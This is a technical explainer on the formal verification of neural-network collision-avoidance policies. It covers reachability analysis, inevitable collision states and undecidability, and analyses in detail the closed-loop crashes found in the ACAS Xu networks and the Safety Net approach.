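# Formal verification of learned collision-avoidance policies

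## What is being verified: policy, crash states and starting states

A collision-avoidance policy is a function that takes a vehicle's situation, such as its speed and its distance from any obstacle ahead, and returns an action, such as "brake" or "turn left". In a learned policy, the function is a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulator, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the actions that scored well. Learned policies now fly drones, drive cars and move legged robots. They mostly work well, but nobody can tell from a network's weights whether some rare combination of speed, angle and distance will make it turn the wrong way. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deployment.

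In formal verification, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings, specifies the situations from which the vehicle may start, and runs software that tries to prove that none of them leads to a crash. The software may find a proof or a counterexample, which is a specific starting situation that leads to a crash. It may also find neither, because it runs out of time or its approximations are too coarse. A proof covers only the model, so it does not apply to wet roads if the model leaves them out.

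### The problem in symbols

Five choices turn "the policy does not crash" into a statement that one can prove: the dynamics f (how the vehicle moves), the policy π, the starting set X₀, the crash set A and the horizon T, which is the number of steps that the proof has to cover. Policy and dynamics together form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state that the policy sees next:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

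The system is safe if, for every x₀ in X₀ and every t from 0 to T, the state xₜ lies outside A(t).

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives a fuller version. The next state is x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, where F is the vehicle's own motion, u the network, B a matrix that feeds the network's output into the motion, δ the length of a time step and ε a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The disturbance may take any value in a given set, and safety must hold for all of them. The paper also allows for a goal that the vehicle must reach, but collision avoidance alone requires only that the vehicle stay out of A.

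Suppose a car has one obstacle in front of it. The state consists of the gap d in metres and the speed v in m/s. The brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², so stopping takes v²/10 metres, or 40 m from 20 m/s. The policy in this example is a simple rule instead of a neural network. Once a second it checks the gap, then brakes at full force if the gap is below 50 m and otherwise holds the car's speed. The crash set is every state with d ≤ 0. The starting set is every state with a gap from 50 to 100 m and a speed of 20 m/s. The horizon is ten seconds, by which time every run from the starting set has ended in a stop or a crash.

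The rule is unsafe, even though it seems to leave 10 m to spare. If the gap is 55 m, the policy keeps the car at its current speed, and a second later the gap is 35 m. The car then brakes, but it still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

### States from which no policy can escape

If the same car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, it has not crashed yet, but it will. Even with the brakes fully on, it reaches the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the idea, defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs "no matter what the future trajectory". LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, works through a car of this kind with unit mass and unit braking force. Its stopping distance is v²/2, so the region of inevitable collision in front of an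 obstacle grows with the square of the speed.

The starting set X₀ must exclude states from which every policy crashes, such as (30 m, 20 m/s), because a crash from one of them is no evidence against a policy. For the car these states are easy to identify, since they are the ones with d ≤ v²/10, but in general this is hard. A robot that can swerve may avoid a small obstacle that it could not stop for, and LaValle's example of an aeroplane that has flown into a cave shows that the region these states form can look nothing like the obstacles. He knows of no practical way to decide in general whether a state lies in that region.

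The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable crashes also matters legally. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 German law that requires automated cars to have a system designed to avoid and reduce damage, with separate provisions for unavoidable damage. Misclassifying a crash makes a car either stop trying to prevent one it could avoid or start preparing too late for one it can't.

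Someone could also err in the other direction, by trimming the starting set until the policy passes. The rule above is safe from every gap strictly between 60 and 70 m at 20 m/s, but a buyer would learn very little from a correct proof of that.

### A crash at any time, or a condition at one moment

Researchers describe a crash as "terminal" in two different senses, and a result can change when one replaces the other.

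In the first sense, a crash ends the run, as when a car hits a wall. Safety then means that the state stays out of the crash set at every time up to the horizon. In the second sense, the condition counts as a crash only at a particular moment. Two aircraft can safely cross at the same point on the map if one is well above the other, so a model that follows only their horizontal movement should count closeness as a crash only when their altitude separation runs out. Most of the aircraft work uses a near mid-air collision as its crash set, meaning that two aircraft are within a specified horizontal and vertical distance of each other. Akinwande and colleagues' definition covers both senses because it gives each step its own unsafe set, A(t). For the wall, A(t) is the same at every step; for the aircraft, it is empty except at the step when their altitude separation runs out.

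*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of a method that computes such sets from differential equations, makes the same distinction in different terms. A reachable set contains the states from which the system can be in the target at exactly the final time, while a reachable tube contains those from which it can be there at any time within the horizon. Safety verification normally calls for the tube. In a model, a car can drive through a pedestrian and be clear of them by the end of the horizon, so checking only the final time would miss the collision. The equations in *HJ-Gauss* (2026) prevent this with a "freezing" operator. Once a run has entered the target, its value cannot rise back above zero, so even brief contact still counts.

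The opposite mistake, checking at every moment a condition that should apply at only one, is less serious. It causes false alarms about aircraft that pass safely at different heights.

### What happens between the checks

Many proofs cover only the instants at which the policy acts, so they can miss a crash that happens between them. Suppose the obstacle is a pedestrian half a metre deep and the car is 4 m long, so the two overlap when d is between −4.5 and 0. If the car starts 25 m away at 20 m/s with its brakes on, the gap is 7.5 m after one second and −5 m after two. Neither state is in the crash set, so a check once a second misses the collision, even though the car hits the pedestrian at 12 m/s. From 30 m the same check catches the crash, but only because the impact falls exactly on the two-second mark.

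One remedy is to widen the crash set. The car never exceeds 20 m/s and is never more than half a second from a check, so the gap at any instant is within 10 m of the gap at some check. Widening the set by 10 m on each side therefore puts the reading of 7.5 m inside it. However, a car that stops 5 m short of the pedestrian then also counts as a crash. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem based on this idea, for drones whose policy issues commands at intervals while a faster low-level controller carries them out. Under the theorem, suitably tightened constraints in discrete time guarantee the original safety constraints in continuous time, provided that the safety constraints change at a bounded rate and the low-level controller strays from its commands by a bounded amount.

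### Following the runs forwards and backwards

An infinite set of starting states has to be checked as a whole. Forward reachability does this by moving the whole set forward one step at a time and checking each result for overlap with the crash set. For example, suppose the starting set contains all gaps from 62 to 68 m at 20 m/s. One second later, the gaps run from 42 to 48 m and every car brakes. The cars stop between 2 and 8 m from the obstacle, which proves that no starting gap in the interval leads to a crash.

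Backward reachability begins at the crash set and collects the states that lead into it. What it finds depends on who is choosing the actions, and Zhao and colleagues give separate definitions. If some sequence of actions has to lead to a crash, then every state of the moving car belongs, since it can always just drive on. If all sequences have to, only the inevitable collision states belong. To verify a given policy one wants a third set, the states from which this policy crashes. For the rule above, at 20 m/s, that set comes in bands:

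| Gap at the start, at 20 m/s | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| up to 40 m | brakes at once | crash, which no policy could prevent |
| 40 to 50 m | brakes at once | stops in time |
| 50 to 60 m | holds speed for one second, then brakes | crash |
| 60 to 70 m | holds speed for one second, then brakes | stops in time |
| 70 to 80 m | holds speed for two seconds, then brakes | crash |

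The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) recommends the forward method for checking a particular worst-case set of starting states, and the backward method for finding out more generally which starting states are safe.

Neither set is easy to compute for a real network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, calls the exact computation intractable in general for nonlinear dynamics with a neural network in the loop. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every state the system can reach and probably some it can't. If this larger set doesn't overlap the crash set, neither does the true one. An overlap may mean that a crash is possible, or it may come only from the extra states.

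A false alarm is easy to produce. Suppose that at some step every car that can really occur has a gap equal to its stopping distance plus 2 m. One car is doing 10 m/s with a gap of 12 m, another is doing 20 m/s with a gap of 42 m, and the rest lie on the curve between them. All of them are braking and stop in time. But the smallest box around this curve also contains a car at 20 m/s with a gap of 12 m, which crashes. That car cannot really occur, but the box includes it because a box does not preserve the relation between speed and gap.

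The standard solution is to split the range of speeds, here into twenty slices of 0.5 m/s, and put a separate box around each. Even in the fastest slice, the worst corner is then a car at 20 m/s with a gap of 40.025 m, which stops with 2.5 cm to spare, so the proof succeeds. A computer can easily handle twenty boxes. But describing a pair of aircraft may take five numbers, and each box needs its own run. Twenty slices per dimension make 20⁵, or 3.2 million, boxes in five dimensions and about ten trillion in ten.

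Padding grows over long horizons, because each step starts from the padded set of the step before. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-dosing controller, cites these compounding errors as the reason closed-loop reachability tools stop at finite horizons. Akinwande and colleagues sort the tools into two families. Propagative tools push a set from step to step and lose too much precision. Combinatorial tools encode the network and the dynamics together as one large optimisation problem, which preserves relationships such as the one between speed and gap, but they do not scale to large networks. Their own algorithm bounds the whole multi-step run at once, and it splits a range of states or the on/off status of a single neuron only where the bounds are too loose. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reviews another approach, which trains policies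 to take the same action throughout each cell of a finite partition, so that there is no network to approximate.

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Over-approximation by itself is sound but incomplete. Exhaustive splitting can restore completeness for the network alone, though the computation needed is exponential in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues write that a policy violates a property if and only if the computed bound lies wholly inside the unsafe set. Read literally, this would count a policy as safe when its bound only partly overlaps the unsafe set, which would be unsound. A proof of safety requires that the bound not overlap the unsafe set at all.

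### Why simulation is not enough

One simulated run can refute safety, as the run from 55 m did for the braking rule. A tester who tried only gaps of 45, 65, 85 and 105 m would miss that failure, because the car stops 5 m short each time. More successful runs would not prove the rule safe, since any finite set of runs leaves the starting gaps in between untested.

Random starts would quickly expose this rule's failures because its bad bands are wide, but a trained network can fail on a much thinner band. If the only bad band were 1 cm wide in a range of 100 m, a thousand random runs would all miss it about nine times in ten. Road testing is even slower. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that establishing an acceptable level of safety would take tens of billions of miles of driving.

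Simulation has one clear advantage in its realism. Zhao and colleagues compare formal proof, simulation and road tests, and rate formal methods lowest on how well the model matches the world, because proofs about detailed models take too much computation. A simulator can include tyre wear and sensor glare, which most models verified so far leave out.

### What no algorithm can decide

Faster computers will not remove every limit on verification. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a closed loop with a neural network ever reaches a given target set, when the number of steps is unbounded.

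The proof uses the network to simulate a two-counter machine, a program whose whole memory is a line number and two counters. Its instructions add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network with three inputs and three outputs (the line number and the two counters) that carries out one instruction each time it runs. The dynamics only feed the output back as the next input. If the target set is the program's last line, the closed loop reaches it exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide safety would therefore also decide whether any such program stops, which is known to be undecidable.

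The construction needs only a single starting state and a network with six hidden layers and whole-number weights. A second version uses one hidden layer, which must be wide enough. The difficulty therefore does not come from complicated physics or a large starting set.

The theorem does not apply to bounded horizons. A network built from rectified linear units (neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) turns a region with flat sides into finitely many such regions. If the dynamics do the same, one can compute the exact set after each step up to T, and the procedure ends. The car's dynamics meet this condition while it is moving, since a second of full braking takes d to d − v + 2.5 and v to v − 5. The procedure may still take a long time. Even for a single pass through a network, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows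 that deciding reachability belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Where the dynamics contain sines or products of variables, the exact procedure is not available, so the tools return to over-approximation.

Without a bound on the number of steps, the same procedure still finds every crash eventually. But if the system is safe, the procedure runs forever, and the user can't tell whether the system is safe or a crash has yet to be found. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a broad class of dynamics, which includes simple models of adaptive cruise control.

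The theorem does not rule out proofs over an unbounded time horizon for particular systems either. While the car brakes at full force, the quantity d − v²/10 stays constant, so a car that begins to brake with this quantity above zero never crashes, however long the horizon. A barrier certificate generalizes this quantity to other systems. It is a function whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the crash set.

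### One decision or the whole run

Much of the literature on "verified" policies addresses a narrower question than the one above. Marzari and colleagues classify the methods by whether their answers are certain or probabilistic, by the strength of the guarantee, and by whether their temporal scope is step-wise or multi-step.

Step-wise verification examines a single evaluation of the network. Given a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y, it checks whether any x in X has π(x) in Y. The survey's example is a robot with a laser scanner and an obstacle straight ahead: under any small error in the scanner's readings, "forward" must never score higher than both "left" and "right". This is an open-loop property because it doesn't depend on what the robot does afterwards. Multi-step verification checks whether any run from the starting set ever reaches a collision, so it needs a model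 of the vehicle. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step, and two of those give probabilistic answers. However, these labels describe how a tool is used better than they describe the tool itself. The table lists NNV 2.0 as step-wise, while *Vancomycert* counts NNV among the closed-loop verifiers.

The two questions can have opposite answers. For the braking rule, "the policy brakes whenever the gap is below 50 m" is true for every possible input, but the car still crashes from 55 m. The car stops safely from 65 m even though "the policy brakes whenever the gap is below 100 m" is false.

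A step-wise check can give a closed-loop guarantee if the property is well chosen. *Vancomycert* describes work in which researchers first prove that a set of permitted actions is safe for all time, then check that the network never acts outside it. For the car, the property would require braking whenever one more second at the present speed v would leave a gap of v²/10 or less. A car whose network satisfies this property never hits the obstacle if it starts outside the inevitable collision states. At 20 m/s the property requires braking at 60 m, but the rule waits until 50 m.

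## ACAS Xu over its whole operating range: searching backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu is a system that gives a drone turning instructions when another aircraft comes near. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the successor to the TCAS equipment that large airliners carry today. A research version made of small neural networks has become a standard test case for verification tools, and most work on it proves open-loop properties. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) instead examines the closed-loop question of whether the drone can collide with an aircraft that starts out of range, at any speed and heading within the system's limits. Bak and Tran's program found such collisions, usually in less than a minute.

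### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X computed its rules from a model instead of writing them by hand. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, in which the other aircraft accelerates at random, the pilot responds after a random delay, and a collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one. An optimiser works backwards from the moment of collision, computes the expected penalty for every action in every state, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty.

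The state in ACAS Xu has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction as seen from the drone, its heading relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right.

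The table has 120 million grid points with five scores each. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put its size at over 2 GB, even after the designers had thinned it 180-fold. A representation under 120 MB would fit the certified computers on existing aircraft, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive. So they trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, rather than to learn by trial and error, following the approach of Julian, Lopez and colleagues in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

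Even small errors in the network's scores can change which advisory it chooses, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores. With an ordinary squared-error penalty, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high, which raised agreement to between 90 and 94%. In simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table on most measures because it smooths over the jumps between grid points.

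Verification researchers have mostly studied a later version, described in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper about a verifier of the same name. This version replaces the single network with 45, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 rectified linear units in total, and takes the remaining five numbers as input. Once a second, the system selects a network by the last advisory and the nearest value of τ, then issues the advisory with the lowest score. Because each advisory affects which network runs next, following an encounter requires tracking the advisories as well as the aircraft. At equal altitude, τ stays at zero, so only five of the 45 networks run.

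### Ten properties that do not establish safety

The *Reluplex* team used its verifier on ten open-loop properties, which later work took over as a benchmark.

| Property | What the network should do | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the score of "clear of conflict" below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Not rate "clear of conflict" worst in the same situation | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
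| 3 | Not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | proved |
| 4 | Not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone | 42 | proved |
| 5 | Advise "strong right" if the intruder is near and coming from the left | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | proved |
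| 7 | Never advise a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | Continue "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | 1 | false |
| 9 | Switch from "weak right" to "strong left" for a nearby intruder | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Advise "clear of conflict" for a far-away intruder | 1 | proved |

Calling these results "proved" needs a small qualification, because the program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the team does not claim that its safeguards against rounding errors make the results fully sound.

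Property 3 sounds most like collision avoidance. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 ft away that are almost exactly ahead and approaching almost exactly head-on, with the drone flying at at least 980 ft/s and the intruder at at least 960 ft/s. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the best score in these cases. The proof took nearly eight hours of computing across 42 networks.

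A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. These distances reflect the size of typical manned aircraft and let a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision.

The advisory that property 3 checks makes almost no difference to the outcome. The aircraft close at about 1,940 ft/s or more and are less than a second from passing each other. A strong turn moves the drone about 22 ft sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 ft of each other whatever the network outputs, so every such state is an inevitable collision state. If they won't lose vertical separation for at least five seconds, they will be over a mile apart by then, and there is no NMAC whatever the advisory.

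Property 3 also accepts a turn in either direction, including towards the intruder. A version that started further out and specified the correct direction would be more useful, but it would still cover only one of the dozens of advisories the drone receives in an encounter.

### The closed-loop problem

Bak and Tran model the two aircraft as points moving in two dimensions at constant speeds. They assume that the intruder flies straight, that the drone turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as it receives an advisory, and that the drone's sensors are perfect.

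The crash set contains every state in which the horizontal distance is under 500 ft and τ is zero. The starting set contains every state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart. This is the limit of the networks' range, beyond which the system always gives "clear of conflict". The drone may fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, both on any heading. The analysis has no fixed time horizon.

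Altitude enters only through τ. Either the aircraft stay at the same altitude, so τ is always zero, or τ decreases by one each second and the horizontal distance between them matters only when τ reaches zero.

### Rounding the state and searching backwards

Analysing 45 networks layer by layer over this whole range would be very slow. Bak and Tran avoid this by changing the system so that it rounds the state to the centre of a grid cell before running a network, which they call state quantization. A cell might be 500 ft wide in position, 100 ft/s in each speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Every state in a cell gets the same advisory, so running the network once shows what it does throughout the cell, whatever the network's size or design.

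They also search backwards, because the crash set is much smaller than the space around it. The networks' range covers a circle about 15,000 times as large in area as the 500 ft circle around the intruder. Only relative position matters, so the program can place the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of the crash. It then divides the crash set into pieces:

The 4 squares of position, 11 ranges of drone speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 altitude cases give 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 combinations.

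For each piece, the program works back in time as follows.

1. It computes every position and velocity from which the last advisory, followed for one second, leads into the piece. During a single second at a constant turn rate the motion is linear, and the program can invert it exactly. The sets don't swell from step to step as the over-approximations of forward tools do.
2. It lists the grid cells that overlap this earlier set. In each cell it runs the five networks that could have been active, one for each possible advisory before the last. It keeps a cell only if a network there outputs the advisory that the drone then followed.
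3. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, the program has found a route from the starting set to a crash, and it reports the piece as unsafe.
4. Otherwise it repeats the procedure from what it kept. If every cell passed for a given network, it carries the earlier set on whole. If only some passed, it cuts the set along the cell borders and follows each remaining part separately.

A branch ends when no cell passes. Suppose the drone was turning strongly right in the last second before a crash. If none of the five networks outputs "strong right" anywhere in the set of earlier states, no run can have reached the crash that way. A piece is safe once every branch from it has ended like this.

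### What the two theorems guarantee

By the soundness theorem, if the program finds every piece safe, the rounded system has no run from the starting set to a crash. The proof traces a supposed crash backwards. Its final state lies in one of the pieces, since they cover the whole crash set. The state a second earlier lies in the set the program computes, in a cell where the right network gives the right advisory, so the program keeps it. The same holds for every earlier second, so the program would have reached the starting state and reported the piece as unsafe. In theory, a branch of the backward search could continue forever without reaching a starting state or running out of earlier states. Bak and Tran mention this possibility but never encountered it.

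When the program reports a piece as unsafe, the crash may be an artefact of rounding, so the program takes a starting point from the route it found and simulates the flight from there with the original networks and no rounding. If that run also crashes, it is a real counterexample. If it doesn't, the program halves one of the cell sizes and tries again. The completeness theorem states that this process ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a crash in the original one.

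Suppose the original system has a crash that survives small changes, meaning that every starting state in some small ball leads to the same advisories and a crash. Each second of flight is an invertible linear map, so the ball reaches the crash set as an ellipsoid with nonzero volume. Once the pieces are small enough, one of them fits inside the ellipsoid, and the starting point recovered from it leads to a real crash. For a crash that depends on an exact value, the theorem relies on a computer having only finitely many numbers, and the search could take impractically long.

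Completeness is weaker here than usual because a counterexample applies to the original networks but, as Bak and Tran point out, a proof applies only to the rounded system. The original network might output "weak left" at one point in a cell and "strong right" 100 ft away in the same cell, while the rounded system gives one advisory for both. The proof would hold in flight only if the aircraft's onboard system included the rounding step. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, although it would make the advisories slightly worse.

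### The crashes

Bak and Tran began with the full range of speeds and the coarse grid above, on a server with 128 virtual processors. Within a minute, the program found collisions in the rounded system, and the original networks also led to collisions from the same starting points. They describe four cases in detail. Speeds given here in knots are converted from the original units.

| Case | Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | Altitude |
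|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | level |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | level |
| Fast drone | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | τ falls from 75 s |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | level |

In the turn at the edge of the range, the system advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 ft, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 ft apart. This is a failure of the policy, because the drone had enough time to avoid the collision even without an earlier turn. At 140 ft/s a strong turn traces a circle with a radius of about 2,700 ft, and holding one in either direction from the first advisory would have kept the drone at least 2,500 ft from the intruder's path. The weak right turn instead leaves it flying almost along that path.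 Bak and Tran suggest that retraining the networks for a longer range might fix this by starting the turn earlier.

The tail chase is worse because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at almost ten times the drone's speed. If the drone flew straight on, the two would pass more than 4,000 ft apart. For the first seven seconds the system advises "clear of conflict". When the aircraft are 54,540 ft apart, it switches to a weak right turn, and it keeps the drone turning right until the end. By then the drone has turned almost 90 degrees into the intruder's path, and the aircraft are 254 ft apart.

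The risk ratio, regulators' usual measure, would hardly reflect this. It compares the probability of an NMAC with the system to the probability without it, over many simulated encounters. A system that prevents a thousand collisions and causes one scores very well. That may be a good reason to install it, but it doesn't show that the system never steers an aircraft into danger.

### A proof for fast drones only

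Since many of the crashes involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next restricted the drone to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. With cells of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the program found all 3.7 million pieces safe in about 32 minutes. This was the first closed-loop proof for these networks to cover every heading and every intruder speed. At one fixed pair of speeds, the search took 60.6 seconds (at most about two hours of processor time). *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports a proof at the same speeds that took 227 CPU-hours for HorizontalCAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu.

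The proof does not extend to much lower speeds. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the rounded system was unsafe, and after some refinement the program found a collision with the original networks in control at 964.1 ft/s. It occurs only when the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. The drone turns right for 70 seconds, and the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when τ reaches zero.

That is inside the crash set by only 1.5 ft, and the run depends on the sixth of the nine τ values, which *Reluplex* lists as 40 seconds and Bak and Tran list as 50. Bak and Tran's run changes networks at 55 and 35 seconds, which fits 50. If 40 is right, the wrong network was in control for ten seconds of the run, which could easily shift the result by 1.5 ft. The same doubt applies to the half of the 32-minute proof in which τ counts down, but not to the three crashes in level flight, where τ is always zero.

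The proof also covers a strange range of speeds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 600 knots, about 1,013 ft/s, as the maximum ground speed in the official standards for ACAS X, so the proof applies almost entirely to drones flying faster than the standard allows. The intruders in three of the four crashes also exceed this limit. Bak and Tran took their ranges from the networks' training data, so it was fair to test the networks over those ranges, but a manufacturer would care most about the fourth crash, where the intruder is within the limit.

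In that case, a 66-knot drone meets a 231-knot intruder and the run lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the advisory jumps from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. The intruder's direction, as the network receives it, flips from −180 to +180 degrees, so the input moves from one end of its range to the other although the physical situation has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause of the crash. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes many errors in their own networks for turn advisories, and propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

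### Would random simulation have found them?

To find out, Bak and Tran simulated random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. They drew speeds and angles uniformly from their full ranges and started the aircraft just outside the networks' range. They ran a hundred batches for each altitude case. Each batch had 1.5 million runs, the number used in an earlier safety study of the networks.

| | Level flight | τ counting down |
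|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in a crash, simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a crash, backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Simulation also shows that the system is unsafe in level flight. About one run in 88,000 ends in a crash, so a batch of this size would almost certainly contain several. When τ counts down, the rate is about one in 21 million, because a random start must also hit the right value of τ. A single batch would then contain no crashes about 93% of the time.

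In the simulated crashes in level flight, the intruder's speed averaged 997.8 ft/s and the drone's 133.4 ft/s. These averages fit the cases above but contradict the paper's text, which describes the crashes as mostly involving a slow intruder and a fast drone. The paper also gives 927.6 ft/s as the lowest intruder speed in any simulated crash and 147.5 ft/s as the standard deviation. Speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with an average of 997.8 cannot have a standard deviation above about 119, so at least one of these numbers is wrong or mislabelled. The backward search found a crash with an intruder flying at 390.1 ft/s, so it reached slower intruders than the simulations did, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

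Uniform random sampling is also a weak baseline. Katz and colleagues describe better methods, such as importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often and then corrects for the bias, and adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures. These methods might have found the extreme cases sooner, but they could not have produced the proof for fast drones.

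Unlike the backward search, simulation can estimate how often crashes happen. The earlier study drew its encounters from a statistical model of real flights, added sensor noise, and found an NMAC in roughly one encounter in 10,000. It could not separate crashes due to noise from crashes due to the networks. The backward search found crashes that occur even with perfect sensors, so noise did not cause them, but it doesn't show how often a real drone would meet such encounters.

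### How much rests on the assumptions

The ideal assumptions make the counterexamples more convincing, because real intruders do sometimes fly straight, and imperfect sensors or slow turns cannot explain the failures. The same assumptions make the proof less convincing, because it covers only intruders that fly straight, whereas the designers of ACAS X optimised the table for ones that accelerate at random. No one could extend the proof to every possible intruder, since one that is faster than the drone can hit it deliberately.

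The model assumes that the drone turns at its full rate from the instant of the advisory. This is a large simplification at the speeds in the proof, because an aircraft turns by banking, and a turn of 3 degrees per second at 1,000 ft/s requires a bank of about 58 degrees. The model also assumes perfect sensing. The real system averages the scores over several weighted estimates of the state, so when the estimates straddle a boundary, it may favour a different advisory from the rounded system, which uses a single state. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can allow for sensor error and pilot delay, but only with the speeds fixed.

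The gap between checks is more serious. Bak and Tran check for a crash only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 ft/s each close at 2,400 ft/s, so they cross the whole crash circle, 1,000 ft wide, in 0.42 seconds. More often than not, such a pass falls between two checks and is missed. This matters most in a proof for a drone at 1,000 ft/s or more, because closing speeds are highest there. Widening the crash set, as for the braking car, would close the gap, but it would add 1,200 ft to the radius and make the circle almost twelve times as large in area. Bak and Tran mention this remedy, but their published proof does not include it.

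The treatment of altitude has a similar gap. The search considers only the moment when τ reaches zero, but two aircraft whose altitudes converge slowly can stay within 100 ft of each other vertically for many seconds after that. If they come together horizontally five seconds after τ reaches zero, the model does not capture it.

Even so, the level-flight counterexamples show that the networks can fail, because they depend on none of the doubtful steps and anyone can replay them second by second. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) has since proposed the system as a shared closed-loop benchmark, and other teams verify it in chosen encounters from small starting sets.

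### Safety Nets: storing the exceptions

Another response is to make sure that the network does what the table does, rather than check whether it avoids collisions. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, do this with what they call Safety Nets. They train a network on the table, run it at every grid point, and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point, uses the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise runs the network. A less accurate network makes the list of exceptions longer but does not make the system less safe.

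They tested this on HCAS, an open-source system modelled on an early ACAS Xu prototype, in which both aircraft always fly at 200 ft/s. It has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each. The networks alone matched the table at 99.65% of these points, leaving roughly 7,500 exceptions out of 2.15 million. Networks and exceptions together take up 4.76 MiB. A related system for climb and descend advisories takes up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for exceptions.

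Christensen and colleagues describe the HCAS result as a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude, but they compare it with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, and HCAS is a far smaller problem. Its whole table of advisories, at one byte per grid point, would fit into about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net, and would give exactly the same answers. The same calculation for the vertical system gives about 35 MiB. Compression might still save memory for the full ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate at over a billion states per network, but nobody has shown that yet.

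An earlier Safety Net, which they also describe, gave a stronger guarantee on one slice of ACAS Xu, with τ at zero and a single pair of speeds. Its developers divided the slice into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They stored the table's entries for every box that failed. Their result therefore covers all the states between the grid points, whereas the 2026 version checks only the grid points and relies on rounding for the states between them.

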